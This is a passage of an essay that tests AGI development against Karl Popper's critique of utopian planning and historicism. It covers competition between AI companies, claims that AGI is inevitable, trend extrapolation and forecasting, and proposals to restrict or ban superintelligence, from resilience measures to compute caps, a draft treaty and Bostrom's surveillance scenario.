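The developers can reply that nobody rules over AI, because several companies compete to build it. A customer who distrusts OpenAI can use Claude, and an engineer who distrusts Anthropic can work for Google. Popper's ideas partly support this reply. According to Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016), he rejected the assumption that ultimate power must lie in one place, and the best societies spread it among rival centres, none of which always gets its way. Altman and Pachocki similarly argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile.

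Rivalry protects people from domination by a single company, but it makes stopping harder. Suppose that five companies see the same sign of danger and that each has a 90% chance of halting. If they decide independently, the chance that all five halt is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, compared with 90% for a single company. In practice they watch one another, which can lower the chance further, since each has less reason to halt if it expects the others to continue. For this reason, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman and Pachocki admit that commercial and national competition is "hard to escape".

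Popper had a similar worry about politics. In the same Economist article, he opposed proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions of many parties. Each party can then blame its partners, and voters can't tell whom to punish. He preferred two large parties, one of which would be clearly responsible. Political scientists dispute this, and many well-governed countries have coalitions. But AI developers could avoid blame in the way he described. If graduates can't find work ten years from now, each developer will be able to say that the others would have built the same systems anyway.

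A second reply is that hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI, and no government forces them to. Customers can also punish a company by leaving, which is a peaceful way of dismissing it.

Letting customers decide works well when the buyer is the one harmed by a bad product, but badly when the harm falls on someone else. Drivers chose leaded petrol, and children who had no say breathed the fumes. An employer may be happy with an AI system he bought instead of hiring someone, but the person he would have hired can't cancel the purchase. Even a product with a billion users has been chosen by only about one person in eight. And people who pay for an AI's help with a letter have not thereby approved the research that their payment funds.

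The third reply, that governments can legislate, is the best of the three. A parliament can bind every company in its territory, including those that would not have stopped voluntarily, and voters can remove its members. In 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The companies' leaders are not automatically entitled to seats in a legislature, whereas Popper's utopian planners had already taken over the state, so nobody had authority over them.

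The public can use this power only if the companies don't gain too much influence over the people meant to restrain them. In August 2025, backers including Marc Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Businesses have a right to campaign, and voters can still reject the candidates they back. Legislators also rely on developers for much of what they know about the most advanced models, and outside evaluators can't always publish what they find.

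The reply is also weaker outside the United States. Most of the leading developers are American, so American voters can remove the officials who regulate them. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to the same developers' systems, but the government she votes for has little power over those companies.

The fourth mark therefore fits the companies better than the countries they work in. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a few people hold the decisive votes or choose who will succeed them. Elected governments can still overrule them, but so far have mostly asked for information rather than intervened in the decision to build AGI.

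## Is AGI being treated as inevitable?

Governments may be holding back partly because they think AGI will come whatever they do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI lends the subject a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects of the AI people already use. Popper called belief in a foreseeable destiny "historicism". He dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to those who fell victim to the "belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

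A consistent historicist would not plan anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a meteorologist, who can forecast the weather but can't alter it. Popper still often found historicism and utopianism together, because each supplies something the other lacks. A planner with a blueprint claims to know what society should become, which people can dispute. If he also claims to know what society will become, he can dismiss their objections as pointless.

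The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, objected that Marx did not belong in this alliance, because Marx's short account of the first steps to socialism was not a blueprint for an ideal society. Like Marx as Marcuse read him, the AI developers have no blueprint, but they could still be historicists.

### Why Popper thought nobody can predict history

Popper's argument has three main steps:

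1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. If we could say today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise" in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligent machine could not predict its own future results either.

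*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (Richard McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not allow for later advances in farming because nobody had made them yet.

Popper accepted conditional predictions about society, meaning predictions that one thing will follow if another happens. For example, an economist can predict what a tax cut will do under stated conditions. A prophecy is an unconditional prediction. Astronomers can safely prophesy eclipses only because the solar system, unlike any society, is isolated, stable and repetitive.

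Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He thought historicists had confused the two, and he gave technical progress as his example of a trend that misled them.

The historian Henry Adams made this mistake in 1904. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal output and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams thought that coal output doubled about every ten years. At that rate, it would have grown about 4,000-fold (2¹²) between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

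A forecaster can predict that somebody will make a discovery without knowing what it will contain. In 2025 someone could have bet that AI would soon prove a famous conjecture, and won, without knowing the proof. But it is very hard to predict when a discovery will come if it needs an idea nobody has had. Popper's argument is therefore strong if AGI still requires several new ideas, and much weaker if developers can build it by doing more of what they already do. Researchers have disagreed about which is the case. In a March 2025 survey cited by the AI Now Institute, 76% of nearly 500 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, though some of them have probably changed their minds since.

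The argument applies more strongly to predictions about what would happen after AGI. If AI sped up discovery, more new knowledge would change the course of history, and forecasts would go wrong sooner. Altman's confidence in universal prosperity is therefore harder to justify than a forecast that AGI will arrive.

### Three kinds of claim

People who call AGI inevitable may be making any of three claims:

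| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is coming, whatever anyone does | Altman wrote in 2021 that the technological revolution was "unstoppable" | Very little, since it has no date and no conditions |
| A measured trend will continue | The length of task AI can complete will go on doubling every 3.6 months | New measurements well below the curve |
| If we don't build it, a rival will | Amodei wrote in 2026 that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast | Evidence that the rivals would hold back too, or could not catch up |

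Only the unconditional claim is plainly historicist. Fisher and Severini trace it to Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the Singularity was more certain than the technical process that would bring it about. He thought that process could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Popper would have said that no one can be certain of a result without being able to predict the discoveries it depends on.

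Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, went further and called the Singularity our "destiny". Under his "Law of Accelerating Returns", each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but the next one takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this law back to the Big Bang. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest wondered what Kurzweil would make of Popper's second step. Kurzweil would presumably answer that the law holds whichever discoveries people make. But it has described only one history so far, which makes it what Popper called a trend.

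Fisher and Severini argue that Mustafa Suleyman avoids talk of cosmic purpose in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* only by treating "technology" as a thing with a fate of its own. James O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint about industry executives in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 Noema essay. When they say we can't stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He argues that they describe AGI as if it were a natural force, which hides the particular decisions and investments that make it more likely.

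Some of these executives may only mean that AGI is very likely given the money and talent behind it, which would be an ordinary opinion badly expressed. Altman can't still mean "unstoppable" literally, because he and Brockman have now named a condition under which they would not build superintelligence.

### How far can anyone extend a curve?

METR's measurements show a trend in Popper's sense. Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is 6.2 doublings from there, and models will reach it in the autumn of 2028 if the trend continues.

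The "if" is the difficult part. Two quantities can both start at 1 and at first double every year, even though one grows without limit and the other follows an S-curve that levels off at 1,000.

| Years | No limit | Limit of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, an ordinary measurement error would hide the difference between the curves. Telling which curve we are on therefore requires looking at the causes, such as how long companies can keep buying more computing power.

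Sceptics can also treat a curve as a law. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fits S-curves to historical data. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%.

Economists offer a better-grounded reason for doubt. A well-known 2020 paper estimated that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so society must double its research effort over that period to keep making progress at the same rate. People who expect AGI soon reply that AI will supply the effort. Fisher and Severini describe this as a contest between bottlenecks and innovations. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates.

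They conclude that the dispute over AGI is mostly about the philosophy of history, and that it needs more philosophers and historians and less deference to AI experts. They are right that someone can know how a language model works without knowing how long a trend will last. But they wrote in January 2025, and METR has since tried to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its estimate is uncertain, but it is evidence, and philosophy alone couldn't have produced it. They also ask whether a machine can be truly intelligent, but that matters little if AGI means a system that does most paid work better than people.

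### A forecast that isn't a prophecy

The AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

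This is a forecast because it has a date, a probability and a condition. Anyone can score it, unlike the claim that AI is unstoppable. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If AI can't beat the experts by the start of 2028, an author who said 65% will score 0.42 and one who said 35% will score 0.12. If it can, the scores will be reversed.

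A forecaster can estimate the chance of AGI without claiming to know what researchers will discover, though a strict Popperian would object that AGI depends on new knowledge, which Popper said nobody could predict. If she gives a 50% chance, she claims only that events she rates at 50% happen about half the time. Her forecast can be well founded without a law of history if she has a good record on similar questions. This reliance on her record is also the forecast's weak point, because AGI will arrive at most once and forecasters have earned their records on smaller steps.

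Expert polls don't remove this weakness. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on surveys to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, so many probably already took the idea seriously.

A prophet would not include the exception for a slowdown, since he believes nothing people decide could change the outcome. But forecasters can use such an exception to excuse a failed forecast. Marx expected revolution first in the most advanced capitalist countries. When it came in Russia, according to McDonough, some Marxists saved the theory by saying that Lenin's genius had let the country skip a stage. If AI falls short of the forecast in 2028, its forecasters could likewise blame whatever pauses the companies have made by then. They could guard against this by saying now how long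 a pause must last to count as substantial.

O'Sullivan makes a different criticism of AGI forecasts in general, that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century and the date has kept receding. The AI Futures Project's date has moved closer instead, and it is near enough that everyone will soon know whether it was right.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

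Developers explain why they are building something they consider dangerous by arguing that competitors would build it anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. He adds that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on.

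Anthropic gives the same kind of reason in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company admits that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this a bet. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than leave that position to others. It adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be proceeding with more caution. This implies that history could have gone differently, which a historicist denies.

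In this form the argument is an ordinary judgement about competitors, and its strength depends on how many of them would have to stop. If only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly continue, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rivals soon match a new model. If all American companies stopped, the result would depend on how far behind foreign developers were and how many advanced chips they could get. Amodei wants to deny such chips to authoritarian countries to give democracies a few years to proceed more carefully. If that works, people can choose at least the timing. If every major government agreed to stop, the claims about rivals would no longer apply. The word "regardless" covers all three cases, but the evidence is strong only for the first.

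The judgement can also be wrong. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly for fear that Japan would come to dominate AI. The AI Now Institute describes the initiative as a failure even by its own standards. Japan had worried about losing the race too, but its rival programme, the Fifth Generation project, also fell well short of its aims, and neither country could have won at the time.

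A developer who relies on this argument should be willing to stop once the rival drops out. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no significant bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

### Does the belief make itself true?

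Popper noticed that a prediction can influence the event it predicts, and named this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose family brought about a prophecy by trying to avoid it. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would drive people to build superintelligence. Fisher and Severini warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. O'Sullivan describes how this could happen, with investors putting money into AGI because it seems near, researchers following the money, and governments putting off regulation so as not to handicap their own companies.

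Whether belief has this power depends on what the companies want. Suppose that a company with one rival values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company builds | 2 | 1 |

The company's best outcome is for both to hold back, and its worst is to hold back alone. If it thinks the rival will build with probability p, then building is worth 2 − p on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3p, so building is better whenever p is above one half. Two companies that each expect the other to build will therefore both build, and their predictions will be correct, although each would have preferred that neither built.

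Suppose that building alone is worth 4 rather than 2 because of the profits. The company will then build regardless of what it expects its rival to do, so the belief in inevitability makes no difference. O'Sullivan says both that the industry manufactures inevitability and that the race is really about profit. These claims are in tension, because the more profit explains the race, the less the belief does. Anthropic's stated reasons fit a payoff of 2, and some of its rivals may fit a payoff of 4. One rival that would build regardless is enough to make everyone else's fears correct.

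Belief isn't enough either, as the failed programmes of the 1980s showed. A prediction can also defeat itself. McDonough suggests that Marx, by publishing his account of capitalism's faults, gave capitalists a guide to preventing the revolution. Warnings about AGI might similarly lead governments to slow it down. The AI Now Institute thinks these warnings have so far done the opposite, by making AI look powerful and worth investing in.

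### An argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Promoters of AGI can claim that it will solve nearly everything without explaining how, whereas promoters of earlier technological fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem. Any present harm or expense looks small compared with what AGI is supposed to deliver. The institute adds that if AGI will soon make the discoveries Amodei expects, someone could argue that governments no longer need to fund science.

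The institute weakens its case by also arguing that AI cannot create anything and only remixes what people have made. That claim has been hard to maintain since November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude produced their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the institute's main objection doesn't depend on that claim. Even if AGI were certain to arrive in 2027, people would still have to decide who should build it, who should own it and what to do for those who lose their jobs.

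In *The Open Society*, Popper criticised a form of historicist ethics he called moral futurism, the view that whatever is coming must be right. Few AI executives would defend that view if asked, but a company that answers every objection by saying that AGI is coming has stopped giving reasons for building it.

Anthropic does better than this, because its promise to delay a sufficiently dangerous model depends on whether a competitor is close behind. If a company reasons this way, its decision to stop depends largely on whether anyone could make its rivals stop too.

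## Would stopping AGI itself require sweeping control?

If a company will stop building AGI only if its rivals stop too, someone needs power over all of them. In practice that means governments, and Popper worried far more about powerful governments than about firms. Anyone who thinks the attempt to build AGI is too sweeping should therefore ask how sweeping the plans to stop it are. The people who propose these plans don't argue from Popper, so we apply the four marks to their plans here.

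### When is a government's response extraordinary?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a normal technology. He agreed that the American economy supported them so far, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. But he took seriously the possibility that AI would soon improve itself. He contrasted this with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

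Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal, and could understand "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling AI products that are too dangerous. They complain that he didn't say what "extraordinary" meant, and offer three signs of it:

1. The measure is precautionary. A government restricts an activity because of harm it expects, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs.
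2. It limits people who are not directly responsible. If criminals might misuse a model, the government restricts the company that built it, and honest users lose access too.
3. It bypasses normal government. A president acts by executive order or emergency declaration instead of going through the legislature.

A measure can be extraordinary without showing all three signs, but Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification for each sign it shows.

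They use nuclear weapons to show how much effort control takes. Keeping these weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue that this control was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar bottleneck in AI, and expect rivals to match the best models within months. A government that tried to contain dangerous abilities would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on publishing model weights and eventually on where researchers may move.

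Encryption is their example of a restriction that failed. American officials feared criminals would use it to hide their messages. They controlled its export, proposed a "backdoor" into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive branch eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, nobody could have counted the online businesses that never opened. Mistaken bans are therefore hard to detect, which matters for Popper's third mark.

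Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every restriction. They call export controls on chips a modest measure, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

### The case for resilience

Their main alternative is resilience, which they support mainly with the history of computer security. For a brief period, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies remedied this without restricting access to computers. They paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and used automatic tools that found flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers had the same tools, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

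Narayanan and Kapoor suggest defending against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They are piecemeal in Popper's sense because each repairs one weakness, and a hospital that tries a new defence can tell others how well it worked.

Resilience is hard to organise, though. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, whereas resilience needs legislators and many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues doubt that defenders can always keep up. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be far cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders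 would win in the end, attackers may get the better tools first.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition won't be smooth, but their essay is about people who misuse AI. It does little to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry about a mistake that would kill everyone and leave no society to recover.

### Proposals for a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Over 50,000 people have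 signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

The two conditions show that the ban's supporters have not decided to keep it forever. But the Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support, so an official could cite a dissenting scientist to keep the ban or a favourable poll to lift it. The Statement also covers only superintelligence, so it would allow a company to build AI that merely equalled people.

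Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had published a more detailed plan that March in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would bar systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans, and encourage "Tool AI" that people can control, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but not general.

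Aguirre would cap the computation behind any model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than any model had used when he wrote, and also cap how fast a model could run. Companies that built AI with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault. The most capable systems would need a licence, and their developers would have to guarantee safety before building them.

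Governments would enforce the caps through the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Manufacturers could build in a lock that disables a chip when its licence expires, and each renewal could require approval from several independent bodies.

This contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck. Both sides are partly right. Scarce chips limit who can train the largest models, but they don't stop people from copying a model once its weights are public.

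Aguirre says his plan needs no intrusive surveillance, because only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate. But he concedes in a footnote that within a country it looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation".

Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute Soares runs, have drafted a treaty that shows what a worldwide ban might involve. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its executive council. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings.

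The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and governments would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills for such research. Countries that refused to comply could face sanctions and eventually stronger measures. The ban might last for decades.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after four years 16 chips could do what took 1,296 (16 × 3⁴) at the start. If the research continued, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips and eventually monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

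### Preparing before deciding

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now but get ready to act well if they must. Their reasons are that nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, that governments regulate badly when they try to anticipate a technology, and that building a competent regulator takes years.

Under their proposals, developers would report on risks to a government agency, and auditors would check that the companies followed their own safety plans. The law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers. Agencies would pay enough to hire experts and would run their own tests on models. Most of this would require little of developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the American government proposed and then abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few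 months.

They also want rules that officials can update. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1. Legislators would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold, which takes much longer than letting a regulator revise it.

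The proposal is "radical" because of how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance that a measure would help is enough to justify it. This resembles the calculation longtermists make about donations, in which a small probability multiplied by an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. A finance minister could not use this reasoning to choose between AI inspectors and hospitals, and no result would show that the money had been wasted.

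They are more careful about power. They leave out broader emergency powers, partly because they think the American government has abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

Their willingness to wait for evidence is close to the open-mindedness Popper recommended. But waiting also removes some options. While a government is still hiring experts, a developer may publish a model's weights, which nobody can then recall.

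### What if one invention could destroy civilisation?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for much stronger control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back.

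Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software checking the recordings for suspicious behaviour. The system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's output in total. Since one negligent country could endanger the rest, some global authority would also have to make every country take part.

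Bostrom adds that governments might have to build this system before the dangerous invention appeared, because they might have only days to act afterwards. But he doesn't conclude that they should build it. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, and suggests starting with partial measures such as closer oversight of biology laboratories. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow experiments with alternatives. Popper would have shared that worry, since no other society would be left to show that things could be done better.

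In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that nobody had shown him data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also warned against basing laws on extreme cases.

Training the most capable AI still takes thousands of expensive chips, so governments could restrict it by monitoring data centres rather than people. This becomes harder every year as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. An early ban would therefore need less surveillance than a late one, but governments would have to impose it with less evidence of harm.

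### Is a ban piecemeal?

None of these proposals contains a blueprint, since none describes a final state of society. They differ on the other three marks:

| Proposal | Scope | Can people find and undo mistakes? | Who holds the power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience | Many institutions, one weakness at a time | Mostly yes | Many agencies, companies and local bodies |
| Radical optionality | A few developers and their regulators | Mostly yes, though agencies can outlast their purpose | Agencies that answer to elected politicians |
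| Statement on Superintelligence | One kind of AI | Unclear, because the conditions for lifting the ban are vague | Not specified |
| Aguirre's caps | Large computing clusters | Governments can adjust the caps, but lost benefits are hard to see | Governments and whoever licenses the chips |
| Draft treaty | AI chips and some research worldwide | The council can lift the ban, but lost benefits are hard to see | A council led by two countries |
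| Bostrom's surveillance | Everyone | Very hard to undo | Police forces and a global authority |

Supporters of a ban can say that it is piecemeal because it forbids one identified evil and leaves people free to do everything else. Popper himself wanted an international police force to stop aggression. Winter and Bullock, who oppose a ban on advanced AI, mention a successful precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Without a world government, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

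But scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer and could watch it recover, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast. If governments banned superintelligence and no catastrophe followed, they could not tell whether the ban had worked or the danger had never existed. A ban might also do harm that nobody could trace, such as the deaths of patients whose cure came ten years late. Aguirre answers that Tool AI could find most of those cures. Governments could test that claim by tracking medical progress under the caps.

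Opponents also argue that worldwide enforcement would need unprecedented central power. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Aguirre points out that countries could enforce agreed rules themselves, as they do under many treaties. Scher and colleagues add that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it.

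The individual parts of the treaty have closer precedents than the treaty as a whole. No existing treaty combines control of widely useful chips with a ban on a branch of computer science, in every country and possibly for decades. A cap on the largest training runs would be much closer to ordinary regulation, especially if it expired unless legislatures renewed it. The danger is that a government might start with the cap and then add the controls on research one by one as better algorithms made the cap less effective.

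### Where governments stand

Governments have so far agreed on much less than a ban. Signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed on 9 November to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the text sets no deadlines or shared risk limits.

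In a speech two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He had said in September that isolated voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them.

On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

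All three initiatives mainly concern information and oversight, which Winter and Bullock want governments to improve before committing to anything. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and trust-building measures, and move to a full ban only later. Governments could therefore take the next step together without agreeing on whether to stop AGI. A ban would need both the United States and China, and neither has signed the Paris Call.
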